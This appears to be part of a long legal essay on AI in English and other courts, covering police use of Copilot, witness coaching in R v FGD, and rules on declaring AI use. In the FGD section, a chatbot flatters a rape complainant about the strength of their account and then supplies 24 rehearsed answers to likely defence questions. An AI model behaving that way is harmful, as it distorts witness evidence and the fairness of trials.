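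Police Professional says the case is believed to be the first of its kind in the UK. Vibe 107.6's *Derbyshire police officer investigated for using AI to create evidence* reports that the Crown Prosecution Service was contacting defence teams and courts that the officer's conduct might have affected. Defendants awaiting trial could challenge the evidence. Those already convicted would need to know whether AI material played any part in their cases before deciding whether to appeal.

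The October allegations are about how the detective made decisions and handled sensitive information. The force referred the detective to the IOPC on 23 June, after an internal review of the detective's use of AI. The IOPC's inquiry began in August and covers May 2025 to June 2026. Derbyshire had approved Copilot in May 2025 for tasks such as drafting reports and summarising information, on condition that officers did not enter operational, sensitive or personal data.

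That condition would be hard to follow, since nearly everything a detective needs to summarise is operational, personal or both. It also does more to protect confidentiality than to protect evidence. An officer could remove every name from a victim's interview, ask for the most tear-jerking statement possible, and create the same problem as in *Gibson*.

A detective should not ask Copilot to justify a decision either, though the reason may be less obvious. Detectives record their main decisions and the reasons for them, partly so that other people can examine those reasons later. Suppose a detective forgets to collect the recording from a neighbour's doorbell camera and then asks Copilot to explain why it was unnecessary. Copilot might write a sensible paragraph about proportionate use of police time. If the defence asks months later why nobody obtained the recording, the file would contain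 a reasonable explanation that is false, because the detective had simply forgotten.

### Instructions to police forces

By June 2026, several police forces had started using commercial AI tools to turn interviews into court statements and to help prepare disclosure documents, according to VinciWorks, a compliance training company. These documents show the defence what material the police have gathered, including things the prosecution does not plan to use, so a wrong entry could hide evidence that might clear the defendant.

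PoliceAI, a new national centre for AI in policing, told some of these forces to stop until they had proper assessments and safeguards. Its interim director, Alex Murray, confirmed this in the week the centre launched, just before news of the Derbyshire criminal investigation emerged. He said that technology for criminal cases must in effect be reliable "beyond reasonable doubt".

Murray clearly wants a high standard, but it would be hard to test software against it. A jury applies the reasonable doubt test to the whole case after hearing all the evidence, and the test sets no maximum error rate for a summary of an interview. If an AI tool wrongly changed one fact in every 200 statements, Murray's standard would not settle whether that was acceptable, or whether an officer's check afterwards would make it acceptable.

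Reliability testing would catch some errors. TechSpot describes an AI-generated police report in Utah in which an officer turned into a frog, because the software had picked up a Disney film playing in the background. A person noticed the error before anyone submitted the report. Tests with noisy recordings could show how often such errors happen, but they would have been little help in *Gibson*, where Copilot seems to have done roughly what the officer asked. A complete ban on using AI to draft court statements would have prevented the officer's request, if the officer had obeyed it.

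In June, Murray described interventions at several forces, not a ban for every force, and the pause was to last only until those forces had completed their checks. Some accounts make the instruction sound broader. In October, Thorne (2026), a computing lecturer at Cardiff Metropolitan University, wrote in *Why police have been told to pause their use of AI* that forces in England and Wales had been told to pause some uses of generative AI, including preparing court statements. Thorne linked this to concerns about accuracy and about where a piece of text came from. The Court of Appeal's warning in *Gibson* is narrower than the police instruction, but it has no end date.

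In June, Murray did not know of any prosecution that had collapsed because of police misuse of AI, but the CPS was still working out which Derbyshire cases might be affected. Collapsed prosecutions are also a poor measure of the damage, because if an AI-written statement leads to a guilty plea or a longer sentence, the case ends normally and nobody may ever look at how the police prepared the evidence.

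Disciplinary records may reveal just as little. Dorset Police searched for disciplinary proceedings it had brought between January 2023 and the end of May 2026 for misuse of AI at work, and found none. Dorset is one of 43 territorial forces in England and Wales, and its officers may have used AI properly. But a force can only discipline people whose misuse it discovers. Derbyshire referred its detective to the IOPC only after reviewing that person's use of AI.

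The Court of Appeal has also asked police chiefs, prosecutors and the committee that writes the criminal procedure rules to regulate the use of AI in criminal cases, the Law Gazette reports. It did so in *R v FGD*, where the complainant in a rape trial had used AI.

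## Witnesses who rehearse their evidence with a chatbot

In *R v FGD* [2026] EWCA Crim 918, the complainant in a rape trial had used a chatbot to prepare for questioning, and the trial stopped when this came out. English law lets witnesses learn how a hearing works but forbids anyone to train them in what to say. Nobody offered an AI's words as evidence in the case.

### Why witnesses may not rehearse

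The leading case is the Court of Appeal's *R v Momodou (Henry); R v Limani (Beher)* (2005), [2005] EWCA Crim 177. In February 2002 violence broke out at Yarl's Wood, an immigration detention centre in Bedfordshire, and fire destroyed about half the building. The prosecution of several detainees depended largely on officers employed by Group 4, which ran the centre. Before the trial, Group 4's solicitors arranged training for some of these officers. The training included a mock exercise uncomfortably close to the real events, according to the barristers' chambers 2 Hare Court (2025).

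The trial judge let the case continue but told the jury that there was "no place for witness training in our country". The jury convicted Henry Momodou and Beher Limani of violent disorder, and the Court of Appeal dismissed their appeals.

Lord Justice Judge said that witnesses should give their own evidence, influenced as little as practicable by what anyone else has said. A dishonest witness will quickly learn from training how to improve their story. An honest one may change the emphasis without noticing, after sensing that an answer is "not quite what is required" or coming to believe that another version is better remembered. These risks exist even if the trainer knows nothing about the case. Training several witnesses together is more dangerous because their accounts may converge.

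Suppose the tenant whose heating failed uses a chatbot to play her landlord's barrister. One question is why she waited until the next day to ring, and the chatbot suggests the answer "I rang as soon as I realised it would not come back on." She had never thought about her reasons, and this one sounds right. By the hearing she may sincerely remember it as her reason, and nobody, including her, could tell whether it was.

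Familiarisation avoids this because it does not involve discussing the witness's evidence. A witness may visit the court and learn the order of events and what everyone there does. Counsel's *Within boundaries* quotes the passage from *Momodou* in which the judges welcome such preparation, partly because it can calm a witness's nerves. Under the Bar Council's *Witness Preparation* (2005), which its ethics committee last reviewed in November 2025, barristers may also advise witnesses to listen to the question and speak slowly.

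A barrister may take a witness through a mock cross-examination, but only on facts unlike those of the real case. The barrister must refuse if the practice might give the evidence "a specious quality". Where an outside agency runs a course, the organisers must keep the written materials. When the Court of Appeal issued the guidance, The Independent's *Friday Law Report* (2005) noted that the organisers must stop any discussion of the real case and explain why.

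By these standards, the tenant could ask a chatbot who will be in the courtroom. Asking it to question her about her own heating would be improper even if it never suggested an answer, because a barrister could not question her that way either. It is easy to move from the permitted use to the improper one, because the same chatbot will do both and nobody is supervising.

### The documents on the phone

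In *R v FGD* (2026), decided on 4 June, the Court of Appeal left out details that could identify the people involved and referred to the complainant as "they". This allowed it to publish its reasons without waiting for a retrial.

The complainant and the defendant had a casual, consensual sexual relationship until the complainant ended it some weeks before the night in question. That night, the complainant was under the influence of alcohol and drugs. The prosecution argued that the complainant would not have consented and was incapable of consenting, and that this would have been obvious to the defendant. He argued that he had not penetrated the complainant or that, if he had, the complainant had consented.

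The complainant was the only prosecution witness. Their main evidence was a recorded interview from shortly after they first went to the police. At Lewes Crown Court, the defence barrister challenged them about where they had been at a particular time that evening. After court, the complainant apparently went through their cloud storage, and came back the next day with screenshots showing where they had been and when.

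The prosecution wanted to recall the complainant so the jury could see the screenshots. The defence asked for a full download of the phone, and there seem to have been earlier problems over disclosing its contents. Recorder Hay, the part-time judge hearing the case, ordered the download and adjourned the trial for some days.

The download revealed two documents containing a summary of what the complainant remembered, followed by 24 questions that a defence lawyer might ask, with suggested answers. The questions came under headings such as "On Consent and Capacity" and "On Your Behaviour After". Asked who they had been communicating with, the complainant replied, "I had put stuff into AI to help me prepare myself for the court". The defence did not accept that explanation, because a real person could have written the documents, but the appeal went ahead on the assumption that it was true.

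In a kind tone, the AI warned that going over the night would be hard and advised the complainant to have someone with them or within reach. A friend or support worker could properly have given that advice. The AI then promised a summary to show "how strong and consistent your account actually is". This praise is more worrying because it came just before the AI supplied answers for the witness to use in defending their evidence.

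No court found that the AI had invented anything. It had summarised what the complainant told it, and it was for the jury to decide whether that account was true. It is not known whether the Bureau's 25 cases include *FGD*, though the count was broad enough to cover it.

### The stay and the prosecution's appeal

The defence barrister, Whitehouse, asked the Recorder for a stay, an order halting the case. He argued that a fair trial had become impossible because no amount of cross-examination could show which parts of the evidence were the complainant's own. The prosecution barrister, Lamb, argued in writing that the trial could deal with any difficulty. But once the Recorder decided that the documents amounted to coaching, Lamb seemed to accept that the case could not go on, and the Recorder granted the stay.

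The prosecution appealed against the ruling, and the court discharged the jury. Paul Jarvis KC, now leading for the prosecution, did not dispute that this was coaching. He argued that Lamb had been wrong to concede that a stay had to follow, and listed other things the Recorder could have done.

| What the Recorder could have done, according to the prosecution | The defence's answer |
|---|---|
| Adjourn so that the defence could investigate, with a new jury if necessary | None recorded in the judgment |
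| Show the jury the documents and recall the complainant for questioning about them | Questioning could not separate the complainant's evidence from the AI's |
| Give the jury a strong warning | The jury could not tell how far the documents had influenced the evidence |
| Exclude the complainant's evidence | There was no other evidence, so the case would have ended anyway |
| Consider, after the complainant's evidence, whether there was still a case to answer | If there was not, the case would also have ended |

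The defence was right that the last two would have been no better for the prosecution than a stay. The appeal therefore depended on whether a jury that had seen the documents could judge their influence.

The Court of Appeal thought it could. Lady Justice May repeated that a stay is an exceptional last resort, and quoted the view in *Momodou* that a trial can almost always deal with even great difficulties for the defence. She could not tell which alternatives the Recorder had considered. In particular, he did not seem to have taken into account that the complainant gave their main account in the recorded interview, apparently some years before the trial and long before they used the AI. There were also texts to friends from the time. If the interview did come before the AI use, only the answers in cross-examination could have been affected, and the jury could compare those with the documents.

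May added that human coaching usually happens in private, so nobody can discover exactly what the coach suggested. In this case, everything the AI had supplied was "fully recorded". The court reversed the stay and ordered a retrial at the earliest opportunity.

The recorded interview is a strong reason for letting the trial continue, and it would still show whether the witness's story had changed since the complaint. It would help less with a question that nobody had asked in the interview. Cross-examination exists to test the account in the interview, and if the witness has practised answers to 24 likely questions, the jury may mistake preparation for certainty.

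Comparing the answers with the documents also has limits. Suppose a witness testifies, "I froze and couldn't speak," and the AI had suggested almost the same words. The witness might have got the idea from the AI, or might have typed it from memory first and had the AI repeat it. The witness's messages to the AI would show which happened, but the court did not know what the complainant had typed.

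The record in *FGD* was less complete than some accounts suggest. *Don't prompt the witness* (Peters & Peters, 2026) describes the jury as having a transcript of the complainant's interactions with the AI, but the judgment describes two documents of AI output. In one, the AI refers to checking in "again" and to "this section", so there were probably earlier exchanges. The defence would want to see those before the retrial.

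The judges also heard no argument that using a chatbot is not coaching. Slaughter and May's *AI as witness coach* presents the case as settling that question. Dechert, another law firm, more carefully notes that the appeal court left the Recorder's view undisturbed and that neither side had challenged it. Someone may still argue that a witness who uses software alone is closer to a person rehearsing in front of a mirror than to one with a trainer. That argument is weak where the software writes the answers, and May's statement that coaching "by any means" is forbidden leaves little room for it.

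Courts still halt trials over coaching. In February 2026, Mountford Chambers' *Charles Hannaford Secures Stay for Abuse of Process in Multi-Handed Re-Trial* (2026) reported a stay in a case with three defendants, after allegations that an earlier prosecution barrister had twice coached the complainant. The defence relied mainly on a different ground, that the alleged misconduct was too serious for the court to let the prosecution continue. That argument is much harder to make when a witness has used a chatbot without the prosecution's knowledge.

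### If the AI had come first, or the record had gone

The decision in *FGD* depended on the order of events. Dechert warns that an early, untouched account "will not always be the case".

Someone unsure whether to report an assault might spend an evening describing it to a chatbot. The chatbot asks what happened next, puts the events in order and suggests words for what the person felt. The next day, the person gives the police a recorded interview, which may now contain the chatbot's order and some of its words. If so, it can no longer serve as an uninfluenced account against which to check later answers. Some evidence supports this concern. Proctor's *AI witness coaching derails UK rape trial* (2026), in the Queensland Law Society's magazine, cites a study by Samantha Chan and colleagues on how chatbots can amplify false memories when they interview witnesses.

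A full log of the conversation would solve much of this problem. The person's first message, typed before the chatbot replied, would be an even earlier account than the interview, and a jury could read it to see what changed. So early use of AI need not make a trial unfair if the messages survive and show whether the person or the chatbot introduced each detail.

If the complainant in *FGD* had deleted the documents and all the chats, the recorded interview and the texts to friends would still have existed. The jury could have heard that the complainant had practised with an AI, and the judge could have warned them about it. But the defence could not have shown the jury the 24 answers, and the complainant might honestly not have remembered which phrases were their own. May's comparison with human coaching would have failed, because the rehearsal would have been as hidden as one in a solicitor's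 office. I still expect most judges would let such a trial continue, because the trial in *Momodou* went ahead on agreed facts about the training.

The hardest case is one in which the only witness used a chatbot before the first interview and no messages survive. The court would have no independent early account and no evidence of what the chatbot had contributed. In *Momodou*, the trial judge withdrew the case against one defendant from the jury where the evidence came largely from trained witnesses. Doing the same in a case with a single witness would end the prosecution.

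Deletion is also tempting, since it can spare a witness hostile questions about the AI. In *FGD* nobody was looking for AI when the Recorder ordered the download. If the complainant had not brought in the screenshots, the documents would probably have stayed on the phone. A judge could distrust a witness for deliberately deleting material, but only after learning that the material had existed.

### What the court told witnesses

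The Court of Appeal said that all witnesses "should be firmly discouraged" from using AI to prepare for giving evidence. This goes further than the ban on coaching. Read literally, it would discourage a witness from asking a chatbot even where to sit, so witnesses would need to ask a person, such as a court official. The breadth is probably deliberate, since a simple warning is easier to follow than a distinction that even lawyers have to look up.

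May warned that in an extreme case a court might have to consider excluding evidence, so the jury would never hear it or would have to disregard it. If the complainant is the only witness, trying too hard to prepare could therefore cause the case to fail.

She also warned that AI use could lead to wider searches of a complainant's phone. The police do not routinely search complainants' phones. They need a reasonable line of enquiry, and the search must be proportionate. Evidence that a complainant has discussed the case with a chatbot could supply that line of enquiry, and the search might then expose other private online activity. The judges were uneasy about the "broad and intrusive" order in *FGD*, though they accepted that it had produced highly relevant documents.

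May's last concern was that personal information typed into an AI might end up in the public domain. A person who types an intimate account of an alleged rape into a chatbot gives it to the company and may have little idea what happens to it afterwards, although typing it in does not publish it.

Similar problems can arise outside the criminal courts. Peters & Peters advises solicitors in civil cases to tell witnesses not to use AI to "rehearse, refine or test their evidence", and to keep a record of the warning. The firm thinks the risk is greater in international disputes, because witnesses may come from countries where lawyers routinely prepare witnesses. In *Witness Coaching 2.0* (2026), Bristows expects that parties in commercial cases will ask for searches of personal and business devices if they suspect AI coaching.

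### The witness with smart glasses

Bristows compares *FGD* with *UAB Business Enterprise v Oneta* [2026] EWHC 543 (Ch), in which a witness got help while answering questions. The witness, Laimonas Jakstys, and a Lithuanian company claimed to own Oneta, a property company. He gave evidence through an interpreter in the High Court in January 2026. Legal Futures' *High Court: Witness coached via smart glasses while giving evidence* quotes Judge Agnello's account.

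Jakstys paused a good deal before answering. The defendants' barrister, Sarah Walker, and the interpreter beside Jakstys then heard interference coming from around him. Walker asked whether he could take off his glasses, which turned out to be smart glasses. A few questions after he had removed them, a voice began speaking from the phone in his jacket.

The phone's log listed repeated calls to a contact saved as "abra kadabra", the last of them minutes before Jakstys entered the witness box. He said the contact was a taxi driver. He blamed ChatGPT for the voice, an explanation the judge said "lacks any credibility". Three days after the incident, he told the court that someone had robbed him of two phones and his passport, but produced no police report.

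Agnello found that someone had been coaching him over the phone, but did not need to decide who. She rejected his evidence "in its entirety". She also distrusted it because other people had clearly prepared his witness statements, and he had signed statements of truth in English while saying that he could not read the language. On 11 March she ruled that another man, Liudas Prusinskis, was Oneta's lawful owner, according to Solicitors Journal's *UAB Business Enterprise v Oneta Limited*.

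Bristows cites this as an example of a court excluding evidence, but Agnello heard the evidence and disbelieved it. The distinction would matter in *FGD*, where a jury decides the facts, because a jury that heard the complainant's evidence could still believe some or all of it.

Agnello also had an easier decision than the Recorder. Jakstys was a claimant who had lied to her about the glasses, so it was fair for his own case to suffer. The complainant in *FGD* explained the documents when asked, and was a witness in the state's prosecution.

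No AI seems to have been used in the smart-glasses case, although Jakstys cited it in his excuse. Saara Idelbi, a barrister quoted by Legal Futures, expects the next coach to be an AI, and mentions stories of litigants in person using a chatbot's voice mode in court to help them answer the judge. She points out that text on a lens or a voice in an earbud might not cause the interference that gave Jakstys away.

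## Rules on declaring and checking the use of AI

The civil courts of England and Wales have no general rule requiring people to declare their use of AI. On 29 October 2026 the Civil Justice Council recommended a limited rule. Witnesses would have to declare that no AI tool had "generated or influenced" the substance of their statements, but lawyers could still use AI for their own arguments without declaring it.

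### Who wrote the report

The Civil Justice Council agreed to set up a working group on AI in January 2025. The Council's *Use of AI in preparing court documents* lists the group's eight members: two judges, a solicitor, a barrister, a specialist in digital technology, a lay representative, and one person each from the Bar Council and the Law Society. The chair, Sir Colin Birss, was the incoming Master of the Rolls when the final report appeared.

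The group had to decide whether rules were needed for "legal representatives" who use AI to prepare court documents. Its remit did not cover litigants in person.

The Civil Justice Council published its interim report, *Use of AI for Preparing Court Documents* (2026), on 17 February. The Council welcomed the new tools, provided that lawyers and courts "kept firmly in view" the interests of justice, and proposed that nobody should have to declare transcription, spell checking or similar help. The consultation closed on 14 April, and the Council published the outcome in July. According to Local Government Lawyer's *Civil Justice Council calls for new practice direction on AI use*, some people had worried that AI tools might "reshape, embellish or otherwise influence evidence". In *Civil Justice Council signals pragmatic approach to AI in court documents*, the law firm Weightmans thought the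 direction of the review should reassure insurers and lawyers who already used AI, and it was right about lawyers' own documents.

### What the group recommended

The final report contains 15 recommendations. In February the group had proposed that a statement of case or skeleton argument should need only the name of the lawyer taking professional responsibility for it. The Law Gazette reported that the group had also suggested an alternative for skeleton arguments, a "specific declaration" about AI. In October the group kept its main proposal and rejected a general duty to declare the use of AI. It also decided not to make lawyers name the tools they had used or ask the court's permission to use them.

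Lawyers would still get a new practice direction, a set of official instructions that supplements the rules of court. Legal Futures reports that the direction would "consolidate and clarify" the courts' existing approach to accuracy and checking, and explain the existing penalties. The group also wants the professional regulators to consider joint guidance and to include AI in lawyers' training. Very little would change for a solicitor who already does what the High Court demanded in *Ayinde*.

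The proposals for witnesses changed more. For trial statements prepared with a lawyer's involvement, the February version would have required a declaration that nobody had used AI to generate the content, including by "altering, embellishing, strengthening or diluting or rephrasing" the evidence (quoted by Doughty Street Chambers). The October version is about "substantive content", which Bot Mutiny describes as including facts, reasoning, arguments and opinions. That seems to leave more room for software that only tidies sentences. But the October version also uses the word "influenced", which could cover an AI that affected the account without writing any of it.

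Lawyers often sign statements themselves on routine matters, such as the date they sent a letter. The group recommended no new rules for these statements, unless the lawyer is giving evidence as a witness of fact.

Experts would be free to use AI for the substance of their reports if they disclosed it. Suppose the court appoints a surveyor to explain why the tenant's heating failed, and the surveyor asks an AI to find patterns in two years of boiler readings. The surveyor would have to describe this in enough detail for the court and both sides to test the result. It makes sense to treat the surveyor differently from the tenant, because another surveyor can repeat the analysis of the readings but nobody can reproduce the tenant's memory of 3 January. *UK judge instructs expert witnesses to be transparent about AI use* (So, 2026) reported on 9 November that a judge had already told experts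 to be open about AI, in line with this recommendation.

Many people who answered the consultation wanted guidance for litigants in person too. The group therefore recommended that the Council and the Civil Procedure Rule Committee, which drafts the rules for the civil courts, consider such guidance "as a matter of urgency".

Birss suggested a strict limit on the length of the document in which litigants in person outline their claims, according to *Birss eyes page limit for litigants in person to state their case* (Rose, 2026). If the courts enforced it, the limit would save judges a good deal of reading, but Hancox ignored the limit he already had. A page limit would also not prevent false citations, since even a short document can contain an invented case.

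The witness declaration may not apply to litigants in person. *Report addresses AI use to prepare documents in UK civil proceedings* (Carolino, 2026) says it applies to witnesses of fact, but does not mention the February condition that a lawyer was involved. If that condition remains, the declaration would not apply to a case like *Godwin*, where neither side had a lawyer. If it has been dropped, litigants in person will be signing the declaration without anyone having explained it to them.

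None of these recommendations is in force. On 1 December, Keers wrote in *Where the burden falls, Northern Ireland’s new AI Practice Direction* that they were with the Rule Committee.

Northern Ireland has moved faster. Its Lady Chief Justice signed a practice direction on 23 November that applies from 6 January 2027 to civil cases in all its courts, but not its tribunals. The direction neither bans AI nor requires permission to use it. Anyone who prepares a statement of case or written argument must check it, and witnesses and experts must make declarations. Keers, a barrister, welcomes most of this. His main reservation is that litigants in person have the same duties as everyone else but may lack the means to fulfil them.

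### What "influenced" might cover

Law360's *Lawyers Left Guessing On AI Influence In Witness Statements* reports that lawyers do not know what counts as "influencing" evidence, and that even routine preparation and research might count.

The worry is reasonable. Suppose the tenant's landlord has 8,000 emails about the building, and his solicitor uses an AI tool to search them and finds one about a spare part for the boiler. The landlord reads it, remembers ordering the part and mentions this in his statement. The AI wrote nothing and his memory may be genuine, but the statement would not have mentioned the part if the solicitor had not used the tool. If "influenced" is read broadly, the landlord cannot sign the declaration.

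The working group's best reply is its explanation, quoted by Legal Futures, that the wording focuses on "the result of such use, not on the use itself". Carolino adds that the declaration would not rule out any particular tool. The group's reply covers research that leaves no trace in the statement, such as a solicitor asking an AI to explain the law on repairs before interviewing the landlord. It does not fully cover the case of the spare part, because the search affected the result.

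The rule's purpose offers a better answer, because the group wants witnesses to give evidence in their own words. An AI that finds a real email has not supplied the landlord's words, any more than a paralegal who found the same email would have. But if the AI summarised the 8,000 emails and told him what he must have been thinking in January, it would have supplied his words. The Rule Committee could settle most of the uncertainty by including a few examples like these in the practice direction.

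The Association of Personal Injury Lawyers (APIL), whose members act for injured people, had raised a related problem during the consultation. According to Legal Futures' *Declarations on AI in witness statements “would reduce efficiency”*, APIL agreed that AI should only correct grammar or spelling in a trial statement. But it opposed the declaration because the documents a witness relies on may themselves be AI-generated, and the other side could use that to challenge the evidence. For example, a man injured in a fall might check the date against a hospital letter without knowing that AI had drafted it from a doctor's dictation. If that counted as AI influencing his statement, hardly any careful witness would be able to sign the declaration within a few years.

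The October wording can avoid this result, because the witness would declare that the statement was not "prepared through the use of" such a tool, and the man did not use the hospital's software to prepare anything. It would still be safer to say expressly that the declaration does not cover a case like his. A vague declaration leaves honest witnesses worrying about whether they can sign it, and lets dishonest ones claim they understood "influenced" differently.

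Witnesses may also be unable to vouch for what their own lawyers did. If a solicitor interviews a witness and sends him a typed draft two days later, the witness cannot know whether the firm's software wrote it. The solicitor would have to ask whoever prepared the draft and then tell him. Making solicitors ask could be the declaration's most useful effect, since nobody at Pinsent Masons asked where the insolvency rule had come from until the judge objected.

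### Three witnesses

A grammar checker should not normally cause a problem. If a tenant writes her own account and the software only corrects spelling and punctuation, the facts are still hers and she can sign it. But many grammar checkers now offer to rewrite whole sentences. If she accepts a suggestion that drops "I think" from "I rang the landlord, I think the next day", the substance of her evidence has changed, and she should restore her own wording before signing.

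The declaration would not have helped Judge Klein much in *Godwin*. The witnesses would presumably have signed it, and he still would not have had their first drafts.

Translation is a harder case. Suppose the tenant writes her account in Portuguese and uses an AI to translate it. The AI has generated every word of the English statement, but if the translation is accurate, it has supplied none of the facts or opinions, so on the most sensible reading she can sign. But if the AI left out "I think" and she didn't notice, her declaration would be wrong even though she made it honestly.

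The consultation had a more practical suggestion for such cases. According to Doughty Street Chambers, the group proposed allowing publicly available machine translation if the party identified the tool, with a provision, if necessary, for the other side to check the result. It also asked whether a human translator who had used AI but was willing to sign for the translation's accuracy should have to answer further questions. For the tenant, naming the tool and keeping the Portuguese original would be more useful than the declaration.

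Now suppose that she had asked a chatbot about the dispute in February, and it told her that courts want to know when the landlord first heard about the problem. In September she writes her statement by hand and starts with the phone call. The chatbot affected what she chose to include, but a leaflet from an advice charity would have had the same effect. She can probably sign, because she did not use AI to prepare the statement.

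The answer should be different if the chatbot had suggested a detail that the witness now remembers as her own. AI would then have supplied part of her evidence, but she could truthfully say that she prepared the statement without it. Because a declaration depends on what the witness knows, it cannot prevent this kind of accidental coaching. Her solicitor would learn more by asking at their first meeting whether she had discussed the dispute with a chatbot, and by keeping a copy of the messages if she had.

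### Whether everyone should have to disclose AI use

The Council's proposal would not cover most of the documents that lawyers and litigants file. Dolan and Hill suggest a much broader duty. They would change the statement of truth so that whoever signs a document confirms either that it is their own and not produced by AI, or that they used AI to help.

A broad duty to declare the use of AI would fit with the candour towards the court that is already central to a lawyer's job. Honest labels would help judges and opponents decide where to look first. If a judge has ten skeleton arguments to read, two of which carry a declaration, and has time to look up the authorities in only a few, those two are a sensible place to start. The duty could also make people inside a law firm talk to one another. The senior associate in *Cork v Smith* might have looked up the rule if Lawyer A had been obliged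 to label the passage.

The working group's main reason for refusing is that lawyers are already responsible for everything they sign. A false citation is equally serious whether a barrister or a chatbot made it up, and a correct citation found by a chatbot does no harm. The Canadian lawyer Barry Sookman made a similar case against disclosure in Canada in *Generative AI in federal Court* (2023). He saw no "cogent reasons" for a declaration where a person had properly verified the content, and thought the duty too broad.

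A label also becomes less useful as AI use becomes more common. If nine of the ten skeleton arguments carry one, the labels barely help the judge choose which to check. People who declare their use of AI may suffer for it, as the witnesses in *Godwin* did when they mentioned ChatGPT.

### What happened in Canada

Since December 2023, Canada's Federal Court has required a declaration in any document that is prepared for a case and contains AI-generated content. The document must include the sentence "Artificial intelligence (AI) was used to generate content in this document". The rule applies to lawyers and to people representing themselves.

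Canada's Federal Court revised its rule on declaring the use of AI on 7 May 2024. It explained that the rule did not cover software that cannot create new content, such as voice recognition or document editing, according to Mondaq's *Updated Federal Court Notice on the Use of AI-Generated Content*. Law360 Canada's *Fed. Ct. judges take to YouTube to address bar’s & litigants’ non-disclosure* reports that the court also promised not to draw negative inferences from a declaration, to address the stigma of making one.

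Almost nobody complied. The court received nearly 28,000 filings in 2024, and Chief Justice Paul Crampton said that "only three or four" of them declared any use of AI, according to National Magazine's *If you're going to be using AI, we want to know*. If only one filing in 20 contained AI-generated text, about 1,400 should have carried a declaration, and four would be about 0.3% of those.

Crampton's remarks in Law360 Canada's *CJ Crampton says Federal Court ‘won’t hesitate’ to impose costs on lawyers* suggest that AI use is much more common than that. He said that when someone at a conference asks who is using AI, more than half the room raise their hands. But these lawyers may use AI for emails or research, and the duty covers only AI-generated content in the documents they file. The true rate of compliance could therefore be better than the show of hands suggests, though it is unlikely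 to have been good.

Declarations may be rare because people fear stigma or because they don't know the rule. National Magazine comments that hardly anyone seems to have read the notice. Ignorance should be easier to fix, and the judges have tried to explain the rule on YouTube and warned lawyers that they could have to pay costs for undisclosed use. If declarations remain rare, stigma will seem the more likely explanation.

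The 2024 figure measures how many people obeyed the rule, not whether those who did made fewer mistakes, and four declarations would be far too few to find out. Not all Canadian courts require disclosure. Law360 Canada counts 19 bodies that now do, but the superior courts of Alberta, Quebec and some other provinces only tell people to be careful, check their citations and remember they are responsible for what they file.

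The Irish High Court takes a middle course in a practice direction that took effect on 1 September 2026. Browne Jacobson's *Irish High Court issues practice direction on use of GenAI* explains that using AI does not in itself require disclosure, but people must be able to tell the court how they used it, and a judge may order them to do so. A person must also verify the content, and asking the same AI tool to check its own work is not enough. Witness statements must include a declaration about generative AI in one of their opening paragraphs, according to DSBA's *New High Court Practice Direction HC142* (2026).

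| Court | Legal arguments | Witness statements | In force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civil courts of England and Wales, as proposed | No declaration about AI | Declaration that no AI tool generated or influenced the substance | No |
| Civil courts of Northern Ireland | Duty to check, with no declaration | Declaration about AI | From 6 January 2027 |
| Irish High Court | Disclosure if the judge asks | Declaration about AI | Since 1 September 2026 |
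| Federal Court of Canada | Declaration of any AI-generated content | The same declaration | Since December 2023 |

The Canadian experience suggests that, for legal arguments, it is better to have lawyers vouch for their citations than declare whether they used AI. The Upper Tribunal's new claim form requires lawyers to confirm that each authority exists and supports the point. This covers false citations whether or not AI produced them. The prosecutor in *LYC* might honestly have declared that she had used no AI, but she would have had to look for *R v J* to confirm that it existed.

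The Council's decision to treat witnesses differently from lawyers is sensible, because nobody can check a witness's memory in the way they can check a lawyer's work, but the wording needs improvement. The Irish duty to be ready to explain any use of AI would be a useful addition, since it gives people a reason to keep their drafts and chat logs without making them declare every use.

### The criminal courts, inquests and Parliament

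The Council's report covers only civil cases. For the criminal courts, the judges in *FGD* suggested that the National Police Chiefs' Council, the CPS and the Criminal Procedure Rule Committee "may wish to consider how to address and regulate" AI, as the Law Gazette reports. They thought the case "unlikely to be an isolated example" but set no deadline.

On 17 November, more than five months later, Dolan and Hill still thought that guidance "would be beneficial across the judiciary". They were writing about a criminal case and mentioned no new criminal rule, though this is only indirect evidence about the response. Criminal courts do not have to wait for the civil courts to finish. Keers notes that a direction from Ireland's Circuit Court already covers criminal proceedings too.

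For now, the strongest statement on the use of AI in criminal cases in England and Wales is the Court of Appeal's condemnation of AI-written statements in *R v Gibson*. It sets out what the police must not do, but does not settle whether a prosecutor has to ask how an officer prepared a statement, or whether the defence must be told about a harmless use of AI, such as correcting spelling.

Some coroners have written their own rules. A coroner investigates violent, unnatural or unexplained deaths, usually at a hearing called an inquest. Dolan and Hill reproduce one set of directions already in use, which begins with confidentiality and the uploading of documents into AI systems. The debate about declarations tends to neglect these issues. Inquest papers often include the dead person's medical records, and a relative who pastes them into a public chatbot for a summary has given them to a technology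 company. A declaration at the end of a document would not prevent this, because the records would already have been shared.

Coroners who issue their own directions can act immediately, but a family's obligations then depend on where their relative died. A lawyer who appears before several coroners may have to follow several sets of rules.

The House of Lords has gone further than the civil courts plan to. According to Dolan and Hill, it recently began requiring people who send written evidence to its committees to state whether they used AI. This evidence is usually opinion and information about policy, and it doesn't decide anyone's court case. People therefore have less to fear from admitting they used AI, so the Lords may get more honest answers than the Canadian court did.

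### Judges and the government

The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's guidance of October 2025 is the current official advice on AI for judges, clerks, judicial assistants, legal advisers and other support staff. It contains no objection to lawyers using AI responsibly, which is consistent with the Council's decision not to require them to declare that use.

In October 2026 Birss issued the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Position Statement on the Judicial use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, which describes how judges use AI, who oversees this and what safeguards apply. According to Scottish Legal News, AI may support the work of the courts but may not replace judges' decisions. Judges have adopted much the same principle as the working group recommended for lawyers, that people may use AI but remain responsible for the result.

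The government has promised less. According to Bot Mutiny, the Ministry of Justice told the Guardian that it was "taking steps" to make sure any AI use in the courts was "safe, appropriate, and properly controlled". It pointed to additional judges, legal officers, modern case management systems and technology for remote hearings. More judges would help with the hours it takes to read documents like Hancox's, but they would still have to find the invented cases themselves.
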